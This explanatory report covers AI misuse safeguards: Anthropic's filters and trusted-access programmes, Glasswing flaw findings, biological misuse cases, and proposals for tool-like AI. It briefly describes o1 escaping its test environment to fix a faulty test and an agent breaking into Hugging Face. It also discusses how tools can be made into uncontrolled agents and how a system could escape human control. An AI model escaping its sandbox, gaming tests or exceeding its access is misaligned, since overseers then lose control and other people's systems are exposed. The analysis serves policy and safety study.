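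The remaining block covers some of the most valuable work the model can do. Anthropic asked the unfiltered Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, the first step in developing many kinds of drug. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Because this is molecular design, a university chemist who sends the same task to Fable 5.1 gets an answer from an Opus model unless Anthropic has vetted the chemist for access to Mythos.

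### The hidden filter on AI development

Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier AI models, such as work on the systems that train them or the design of specialised chips. It worried that this help would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Unlike the filters for biology and cybersecurity, the first version of this restriction was hidden from users. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original passage from the model's documentation, which mentions altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity as possible methods.

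The passage was on page 13 of a document more than 300 pages long, and critics found it within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports fears that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would prevent academic research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, complained that Anthropic had covertly taken away access he needed for his work, and called the policy "anti-safety". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research.

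Anthropic had estimated that the filter would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. That share could still include a lot of safety research, because people who study how dangerous behaviour arises in training often have to train models themselves. But the complaints came within about a day of the release, so they are better evidence of what researchers feared than of how much work the filter interrupted.

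A hidden filter also makes interruptions hard to document. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the company weakened it. If the researcher were measuring how well Fable 5 can build other models, the result would be too low, and the model would appear safer than it is.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Under the revised policy, flagged requests visibly go to an Opus model, as flagged biology requests do. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

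The visible notice solved the problem of deception, and a researcher who sees it can at least switch to another tool. But it did not help the filter distinguish careless developers from careful ones. Both may ask how to fix the same fault in a training run. Anthropic worries about how the developer will protect the finished model, and that can't be seen from the request.

### Missed harmful requests

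Anthropic has published more about the harmless requests its filters block than about the harmful ones they let through. In the documentation for Fable 5.1, it reports that its classifiers "fully saturate" a cybersecurity test of recall, the share of harmful examples they flag, meaning they caught essentially all the examples. But Anthropic chose those examples, and a classifier that catches them all can still miss an unfamiliar request.

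Anthropic's announcements about the filters do not report how often the filters miss harmful requests in real use, and the August announcement on biology gives no miss rate at all. A real-world rate would be difficult to measure because Anthropic would have to identify which requests that passed the filter came from people who meant harm, and if it could do that reliably, it would already have a better filter.

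The measurements of false positives have a related weakness. To estimate how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions with older models and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. That grader also could judge only by the content. If an attacker's session looked defensive, the grader would have labeled it defensive, and blocking it would have counted as a false positive.

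Theory and experience both show that content filters cannot catch everything. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust against attempts to bypass its safeguards.

### How much the content reveals

The third premise is false as a general claim. Filters can use content to tell ransomware from repairs and a patient's question from a virologist's. Anthropic's revisions in August and September show that a supplier can stop blocking many harmless requests by writing better rules.

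The premise is much closer to the truth for penetration testing, exploit writing, virology, molecular design and the training of large models, where a legitimate request and a harmful one can have the same content. Irregular suggested in 2024 that suppliers should require some form of verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of difficulty. Basic techniques are easy to find elsewhere, whereas the people who need expert techniques mostly work for organisations that a supplier can identify. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction and, for difficult work, relies on knowing who is asking.

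Filtering also takes more work as models improve. A model that knows little virology can answer virology questions without much risk. Anthropic's earlier models had classifiers for harmful chemical and biological uses, but the company added much broader ones for Fable 5 because the model was good enough at research to be dangerous.

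## Giving different users different access

A supplier that knows who is asking can give two people different answers to the same request. Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the general public does not get. The fourth premise of the inseparability argument is that suppliers cannot tell harmful users from harmless ones, and if that is true, trusted access should fail. Anthropic and OpenAI now run such programmes for security teams and biologists, so there is some evidence about how well it works.

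### Wybitul's proposal

Filters that read only the conversation have to guess the user's purpose from text that the user can fake. Wybitul proposed in 2025 to get that information from a source that is harder to fake, in four steps:

1. The supplier defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
2. A user who needs a category proves an affiliation. An outside company that already verifies identities checks the user's work email address and asks the institution to confirm.
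3. When the user sends a request, a classifier assigns the model's answer to a category.
4. The system releases the answer only if the user's credentials match the category.

Wybitul would start with two tiers. Everyday questions and general programming would need no credentials, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need an institution's confirmation. If an unverified user made a second-tier request, the system would refuse and state which credential was missing. If the classification was uncertain, the model would answer and the system would log the exchange for review. Verified users would get answers immediately, with logging in the background, but the system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

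The third step is meant to stop attackers who split a suspicious request into innocent-looking questions. An answer about which viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise counts as virology whatever the reason for asking, so no unverified user could get it, whether an attacker piecing answers together or an immunology student.

The scheme still needs a good classifier, and a small one may miss things that the model it monitors understands. Wybitul suggests building the detector into the model by training a small module to be the only part that learns the risky subject. The model would have to switch on this module to answer a virology question, which would trigger the credential check. This resembles knowledge localization, but it is a theoretical design that Wybitul did not test. The programmes now running use ordinary classifiers.

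### Fable, Mythos and the cybersecurity programmes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they are one model, but vetted users of Mythos get looser filters on cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same terms.

Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program. It used to have one level of access, but in October Anthropic divided it into three. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how the levels differed when Anthropic ran 50 cybersecurity tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, a model below the Mythos class:

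| Access | Intended work | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Public | General use | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Incident response, taking malware apart, checking flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | The above, plus authorised penetration testing | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of safety systems, for a few organisations | Not reported |

With Red Team access the model completed 34 of the tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The supplier can therefore give users partial access, as well as full access or none. An incident responder, for example, gets help with the daily work of defence but not with most of what a penetration tester does.

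According to Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026), Anthropic decides who gets access by reviewing applications itself, and it blocks prohibited uses for every participant. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is similar. The security website AppSec Santa (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic's programme began. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the users with unrestricted access to OpenAI's cyber models are vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

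A supplier can also give people the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Business customers can have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. These customers need much less vetting because they cannot ask Mythos for an exploit, although a list of flaws in a widely used open-source program would still be useful to an attacker.

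### Project Glasswing

The largest test of trusted access so far is Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026 by giving about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. In June it added about 150 more. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that the newcomers came from more than fifteen countries and from sectors such as energy, water and health care, and that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic chooses the participants with the US government, and they must meet its security requirements.

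Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By the end of July, they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to October figures in The Hacker News. Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the real impact was at least five times greater, because only some partners had answered its survey.

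Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what it has found in open-source software, but few of the findings are marked as fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been checking the ledger since the spring. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 37,966 findings on November 2, 217 of them marked as fixed. The ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since September 8.

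The ledger probably misses some repairs. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger also leaves out what the partners repaired in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But outsiders can't add up these repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details and was asking people to trust it.

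Some of the findings were also wrong or minor. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that transfers data, received 34 reports from Anthropic's automated scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the low number could mean either that the flaws were harmless or that defenders repaired the important ones in time.

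### Programmes for biologists

Biologists can get access to Mythos through a separate program, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It loosens the filters for professional research and development but keeps the model's other safeguards, much as Wybitul's proposal to match credentials to categories would. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, though it did not say how many. Researchers can now apply.

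There is little to report yet about what participants have achieved, but Anthropic's own experiments suggest what they could gain. In the protein-design test mentioned earlier, Mythos 5.1's designs for three of the targets bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in a design company's competitions (for one of the three, Anthropic compared only designs aimed at the same part of a virus protein). Within days, the model also rewrote the code of seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic says this would normally take a team of engineers weeks, and many academic laboratories could not afford such a team.

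OpenAI requires more of institutions than of individuals. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard filters can hinder researchers doing beneficial work. The terms of its biology access programme limit customers to the research described in an approved application, such as vaccine development or public-health work, and require formal assurances about how they will take part.

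### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

A credential shows who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. This matters in biology, where the people best able to make a weapon are qualified scientists with a laboratory.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries:

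- Researchers sought help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The authors seemed to be civilians, but a military institute was to do the work.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals.
- A customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. It took about an hour.
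- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a program to optimise their components. The stated aim was painkillers, but some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The filters blocked the chikungunya requests and confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. They let the other three through. The orthopoxvirus application was about weakening a virus, which is also a way to make a vaccine, and the filters were never meant to stop research on new toxins. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer its best biology capabilities was through programmes for trusted users.

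But several of these scientists would have had credentials. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional setting, and the orthopoxvirus laboratory had high-containment facilities. Wybitul's first version requires a work email address and the institution's confirmation, and neither would have distinguished them from a vaccine team. Their location would have kept them out, since all five cases involved people evading Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. A scientist in a permitted country with equally ambiguous plans might well get access.

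Scientists can also work on a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons and let most of them believe that their work was basic or defensive. Interviewing those researchers about their intentions would not have revealed the programme's purpose.

The usual reply is that vetting should be followed by monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows its approach from banks, which check a new customer's identity and then watch the account for suspicious transactions. It proposes combining a verified identity with screening of the model's answers and analysis of a user's behaviour over time, because identity checks alone cannot detect someone who drifts into misuse and monitoring alone cannot establish who is responsible. If a vaccine researcher began asking about spraying equipment,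 the company would notice the change and know whom to ask about it.

Monitoring requires records, which many customers don't want a supplier to keep. Mythos users must accept 30 days of data retention by default, although some cybersecurity customers are exempt. Anthropic's planned alternative stores the records on the customer's own systems. Automated monitoring still runs there, but the customer does any human review unless the parties agree otherwise. This protects a hospital's secrets and should catch a rogue employee, but it is a poor check on misuse by the institution itself.

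People who read the September report disagree about how alarming it is. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called the cases "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI. David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit NTI, was encouraged that Anthropic had caught the cases, and argues in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the risks remain manageable. Anthropic's published evidence does not fully support Weber's description. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Stiefel's optimism also needs qualifying, because the people behind the chikungunya platform returned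 within days of losing their accounts.

Criminals can also steal credentials. In another of Anthropic's cases, they took an AI access key from a company's software vendor and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos. That is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected in the first few months after those models appeared.

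### People without an institution

Vetting is easiest for people with a well-known employer. In April 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton asked Claude about new settings in git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code, and the model's filters blocked the question as a violation. He was also unimpressed that Anthropic was choosing by hand who could use Mythos (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*).

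This has become less of a problem in cybersecurity. The AppSec Santa author was also blocked one morning, applied to the Cyber Verification Program, and had approval by the afternoon. People on ordinary paid plans can apply, though approval does not give access to every tier.

Outsiders have a harder time getting access for biology. A small company without an OpenAI service agreement does not meet that programme's terms, however careful its scientists are. Anthropic separately offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, but the head of the laboratory has to apply, and the laboratory has to belong to an academic or non-profit institution. Anthropic says biologists and chemists who get a subscription are still limited to its Opus models.

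Foreign users may have to wait longer for access. The US government restricted Mythos 5.1's predecessor by nationality, and when Mythos 5.1 came out a few months later, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

Being denied access probably hurts a biologist more than a security engineer. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in software that hospitals everywhere use, a hospital in Nairobi gets the repair too. But a researcher in Nairobi who studies a local disease gets nothing when a vetted laboratory in Boston works on something else.

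### Who chooses the trusted users

For decades a security company's advantage came mainly from its staff, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it now also depends on access to models, which gives AI companies influence over which security companies succeed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these access decisions because it sells Claude Security and also decides which other security companies can use the model behind it. Those companies would find it hard to complain loudly about a supplier they need. In biology, if a government is involved in deciding who gets access, officials might also favour research they like or scientists from friendly countries.

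Part of Anthropic's answer is to let other security companies build Mythos into their own products. Wybitul's design would limit a supplier's discretion more, because the requirements would be public and an outside company would do the checking. *Know Your Scientist* would rely on the vetting that universities and research institutes already do when they hire people and review experiments. Either proposal would make it harder for a supplier to refuse a competitor without a reason. Both leave open who should set the requirements, and both favour people who already belong to an institution.

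Companies would keep this power without the programmes, because a company that hosts a model can always refuse to serve someone. Without trusted access, it would either withhold the dangerous capabilities from everyone or offer them to everyone.

### How long a head start lasts

No supplier can vet the users of an open-weight model. Once such a model matches Mythos, an attacker can download it and ignore the access programmes. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. At that rate, they would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November, and would match Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027.

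Anthropic therefore defends Glasswing as a head start that gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models reach the public or criminals. This claim is more modest than saying that vetting permanently separates harm from benefit, and it holds despite the objection about open-weight models as long as defenders use the time.

Developers can shorten the gap through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories did this covertly, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, so restricting access seems to have protected those models.

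The protection is incomplete because Fable is the same model and anyone can use it. Anthropic's research found that a copy trained on a model's exchanges, a method called distillation, can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those exchanges hardly mention the subjects, because it picks up the original's general reasoning. The filters don't carry over to the copy. Fable 5.1 has new defences against distillation, but the longer it is public, the more material other developers can collect for training.

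How long a head start lasts also depends on how fast people repair their software. As of May 22, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Anthropic said that month that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Giving more defenders access to Mythos lengthens the list of flaws but doesn't give the volunteers who maintain open-source software more time to fix them. Anthropic's $35 million fund, which awards credits for its models, is aimed partly at this problem.

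Releasing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on any computer that hasn't been updated. Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. If attackers have a model that good, a head start that ends when the repair is released does little for a company that takes a month to install updates.

Biology has no list of flaws to work through, so a head start has to be used for other preparations. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that Mythos caught governments underprepared, and that they should build ways to check biological safeguards before a model makes a similar leap in biology.

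## Narrow tools, agents and general systems

Filters and vetting are ways to control a model that can already do dangerous things. Developers could instead build only the kinds of system that are safer to begin with. The British MP Sarah Edwards put this idea to the AI Security Institute at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026. She said she did not see "why we need to train them on everything in the world entirely", and suggested that models for very specific public-sector tasks would be much easier to contain.

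Edwards proposed giving up general systems in favor of narrow ones. Others would keep systems general but give up their ability to act. These two proposals prevent different harms.

### Breadth, skill and agency

Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and skill is how well it does them. Agency is the pursuit of goals through actions, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls these properties generality, intelligence and autonomy, and gives examples of systems that have some of them without the others:

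| System | Breadth | Skill | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | Low | Low | High |
| Small language model | High | Low | Low |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Low | High | Low |
| Self-driving car | Low | High | High |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | High | Low | High |
| Expert system that only answers questions | High | High | Low |

Agency is a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that only estimates probabilities has no such preference. Intelligence, which is close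 to "skill" in the table, covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters.

### Drexler's separate services

Many writers on AI risk have pictured advanced AI as a single mind that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that nobody needs to build one:

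1. People value AI for the services it provides, such as translation or engineering design.
2. Different services need different capabilities, which separate systems can supply.
3. The main attraction of a general system is that it can learn new tasks. But AI can also automate the research that produces new AI systems, so developing a new service can itself be a service.
4. A large enough collection of services could therefore do whatever a single general agent could do.

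This plan is meant to remove the reason for building a powerful agent that nobody can control. In principle it keeps all the benefits, even at superhuman levels of skill. Developers could test each component separately, limit the information it receives, and use independent systems to check its proposals for faults. Some of the services would be agents, but their tasks would be bounded.

Drexler also partly answers Edwards. A translation system works better with broad knowledge of the world, because it has to work out what a sentence is about, but it still only translates. Similarly, a tax office could use a broadly trained model only to sort letters and give it no means of doing anything else. That limits what the system does in the office, but anyone who copies the model's parameters or gets round the restrictions can still use its other capabilities.

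Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. But in 2023 he acknowledged that a single general language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex, though it did not settle the matter.

Drexler's report acknowledges the remaining risks and finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build AI would make a dangerous agent easier to build, and Drexler expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it. Criminals could also use the services, and several services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

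### Aguirre's case for tools

Aguirre, a physicist, thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People have this combination, but no software has had it so far, so a system that did could replace people outright and would be very hard to control. Aguirre wants governments to prevent such systems and let developers build the rest, which he calls Tool AI. He compares these tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, unlike a pet tiger.

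The proposal aims to prevent loss of control and the wholesale replacement of human workers. Aguirre admits that tools would still displace many workers, improve scams and make online content more addictive. They could also give one malicious person as much help as a team of chemists could, so he would restrict the public release of powerful models.

Aguirre argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI, partly because good tools would make existing biologists and doctors much more productive. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, but says that almost everyone would still get the benefits if humanity waited until it could build the stronger systems safely. The exceptions would include people who die of those diseases in the meantime. His campaign's website, Keep the Future Human, also presents the restriction as one that could end once developers can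 guarantee that such systems are secure.

Aguirre accepts some generality in AI systems. A developer could spend half its computing budget on general training and the other half on a few chosen tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in one field and have nearly human general knowledge to fall back on. Such general knowledge might be necessary even for a narrow task like driving, because a self-driving car can't handle unusual situations safely without a good deal of information about the world.

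In March 2025 he judged tools "probably manageable", at least as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. That reassurance doesn't apply to the best models of 2026, which are much more powerful, and Anthropic already withholds some of their capabilities from the public.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose keeping an AI's breadth and skill but removing its goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

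The world model gives each theory a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

Probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability the theory gives to the answer)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. One implies a new drug is harmless, and the other implies a 20% chance of serious injury. An ordinary model might settle on either theory, but Scientist AI should report a 10% chance of injury.

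Several features are meant to keep goals from developing. Training depends only on a fixed dataset, not on what happens after the system answers. Each question has one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. It also keeps no memory between questions. If a prediction might influence events, as an election forecast can, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

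Scientist AI could still help with experiments by proposing those likely to reduce uncertainty most, which people would then carry out. An experiment can help scientists choose between two theories only if the theories predict different results. The system could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

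The proposal addresses accidental loss of control. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still use the system to design a biological weapon or write propaganda, and they want separate safeguards and laws against misuse. The design was also far from a working product. Researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, and the strongest safety guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit.

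### Turning a tool into an agent

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, helped popularise the distinction between tools and agents. In a passage reproduced in the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky describes both as programs that calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

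Karnofsky thought it reassuring that programmers could separate the calculation from the action. But this also means that someone else can put them back together. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this with Scientist AI:

1. Ask what an agent would do next to achieve a certain goal.
2. Have other software carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the next question.
4. Repeat.

The user supplies the goal, and the surrounding software supplies the memory and the actions. Scientist AI itself need not change at all.

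Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to check questions and answers for danger. A company can enforce such a check on its own servers, but not on an open-weight model. Aguirre suggests training models to be bad at planning. This would be harder to undo than a check, but it would also make the models less useful to a scientist who wants help planning a year of experiments.

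A tool might even recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all the resources its user controls, including the tool itself. The best plan may be to let the tool act. The user can refuse, so the argument shows only that refusing may mean accepting a worse plan.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on MIRI's companion site, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The o1 example is good evidence about models that learn by attempting tasks, but weaker evidence about Scientist AI, which would learn differently.

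### Why agents tend to win

Gwern argues that people will choose agents over tools. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each action. If the person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. As AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the case for removing them gets stronger.

The person may eventually also make the results worse. When chess players first teamed up with computers, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human made a mistake.

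Gwern also claims, more surprisingly, that agents will be better at answering questions. A system that can act can choose which data to study, run a program to check its reasoning, or spend longer on a hard problem. An agent can also just answer the question, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument doesn't show that an agent is as safe as a tool, or that its advantage is large in every field.

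The size of the advantage depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If a laboratory experiment takes five days and a scientist needs an hour to approve it, removing the approval saves less than 1% of the time. If a program takes one minute to test and a programmer takes nine minutes to approve each change, removing the approval makes the work ten times as fast. So giving up agency may slow work only slightly in much of biology but greatly in software.

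Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor a fast process without taking part in every step. They can, but a system that works unsupervised between reviews already has some agency. Bengio's guardrail avoids the delay by having software check each action. That software would have to be extremely accurate and at least as capable as the agent it checks. If it wrongly blocked one harmless action in 1,000, a task of 1,000 actions would have about a 63% chance of being interrupted at least once.

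### The price of giving up agency in 2026

When Aguirre wrote, general AI systems mostly answered questions, and companies were only beginning to promise agents that could do a person's work. Companies now sell such agents to the public, and the agents do much of the most valuable work. They write and test software for hours at a time, and O'Brien uses them to run his experiments. Banning agency would now take away something many people rely on.

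Harm from AI agents has also become less hypothetical. In July, an agent broke into Hugging Face, apparently by accident. A system that could only answer questions could not have done this unless someone carried out its instructions.

Since agency has several parts, developers can limit it without removing it. Bengio and colleagues mention restricting an agent's actions, its field of knowledge or how far ahead it can plan. A programming agent that works on a copy of the code, on a computer with no internet connection, keeps much of its value and can't attack other people's systems as long as the isolation holds. Limiting agents looks more practical than a general return to tools, although an agent that books travel or negotiates with suppliers needs access to the outside world.

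### How much science needs general systems

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of specialised AI in science. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of 2023. Bengio and colleagues cite it as scientific progress made without an agent. It supports their case, but protein folding suits a narrow system unusually well, because the question is well defined and scientists had already measured the shapes of many proteins.

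Much scientific work is less tidy, because a researcher has to read papers, write programs, notice that an instrument is faulty and decide what to try next. General models are useful for this work, and they now also do well on some specialised tasks, as Claude Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's protein-design test.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of AI's scientific benefit comes from narrow tools and how much from general systems, and the two are becoming harder to separate. When Mythos 5.1 speeds up a specialised biology model, both contribute to any discoveries that follow. Drexler's plan also depends on AI that can develop new services. Without general systems, people would have to build each narrow tool themselves, and tools for rare diseases might not attract enough funding.

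Aguirre's claim that tools can provide almost everything is plausible for problems like protein folding but unproven for science as a whole. He bases it partly on the economist Michael Webb's opinion that GPT-4-era models could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth without any larger ones. Even if Webb is right about growth, people would still lose whatever only the newer models can do.

### Narrow tools in the wrong hands

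Narrowness does little to prevent misuse within a tool's own field. MegaSyn did only one kind of task and had no agency, yet it could search for poisons as easily as for medicines. Aguirre accepts this and would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and could only answer questions.

Limiting a model to one field can prevent its misuse in another. A model that knows only tax law, for example, won't help anyone alter a virus. Making such a model is harder than it sounds, because it still needs broad training to understand the letters people write. Bengio and colleagues propose distilling a specialist from a general model, but Anthropic's research on distillation suggests that the specialist could inherit more than its developer intended.

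Edwards's suggestion therefore works best for the public-sector jobs she had in mind. A benefits office loses little if its model can't discuss virology or write exploits. But a public-health laboratory needs a model that can discuss virology, and the government's cybersecurity staff need one that can write exploits, so either model would still be dangerous if misused.

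## Harms that come from the intended use

Some harms would remain even if every user meant well and the system worked as designed. For example, a benefits office could use a narrow, secure model exactly as its supplier intended and still dismiss half its clerks. A misuse filter would not prevent those job losses, because nobody asked the model for anything dangerous. Fraud is not such a harm because it requires a fraudster, and neither is a wrong dose from a chatbot, because it requires a malfunction.

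The harms that pass fall into three groups:

- **Harms to the user.** A student who has a model write every essay may not learn to write.
- **Harms to other people.** An employer saves money and an employee loses a job.
- **Harms that appear only when many people do the same thing.** One firm that stops training junior programmers can hire experienced ones from its rivals. If every firm stops, there will eventually be nobody to hire.

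When the intended use causes the harm, there is no bad user to exclude, so separating the harm from the benefits requires changing the system's design, the setting in which people use it, or who receives the gains.

### Learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed research on AI in schools and universities for the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published by Stanford. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the hub's collection met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. A strict standard matters because peer review can miss serious flaws. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found such flaws among 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions.

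Students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster, then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. On an American mathematics platform, students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the easily pasted kind in supervised tests.

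In another experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or ordinary resources. The AI group knew more, immediately and a week later. But students who mainly had the AI draft their essays lost their advantage when they later wrote without it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because the researchers did not assign students to different ways of using the AI. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD also found that students often do better work with AI, but that the gains tend to disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access.

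Much of this harm looks like a removable side effect. A teacher sets an essay for the practice and nobody needs the essay itself, so a student who has to write it without AI loses little except some free time. Outside school, having AI do the writing may do no harm. A shopkeeper who needs one letter to the tax office, for example, has no reason to practise writing such letters.

It is less clear which design removes the harm. Turkish high-school students did better with a tutor that gave hints than with a general chatbot. But American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation than when it began with hints. A tutoring tool for American middle-school students improved their results on practised material only if they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

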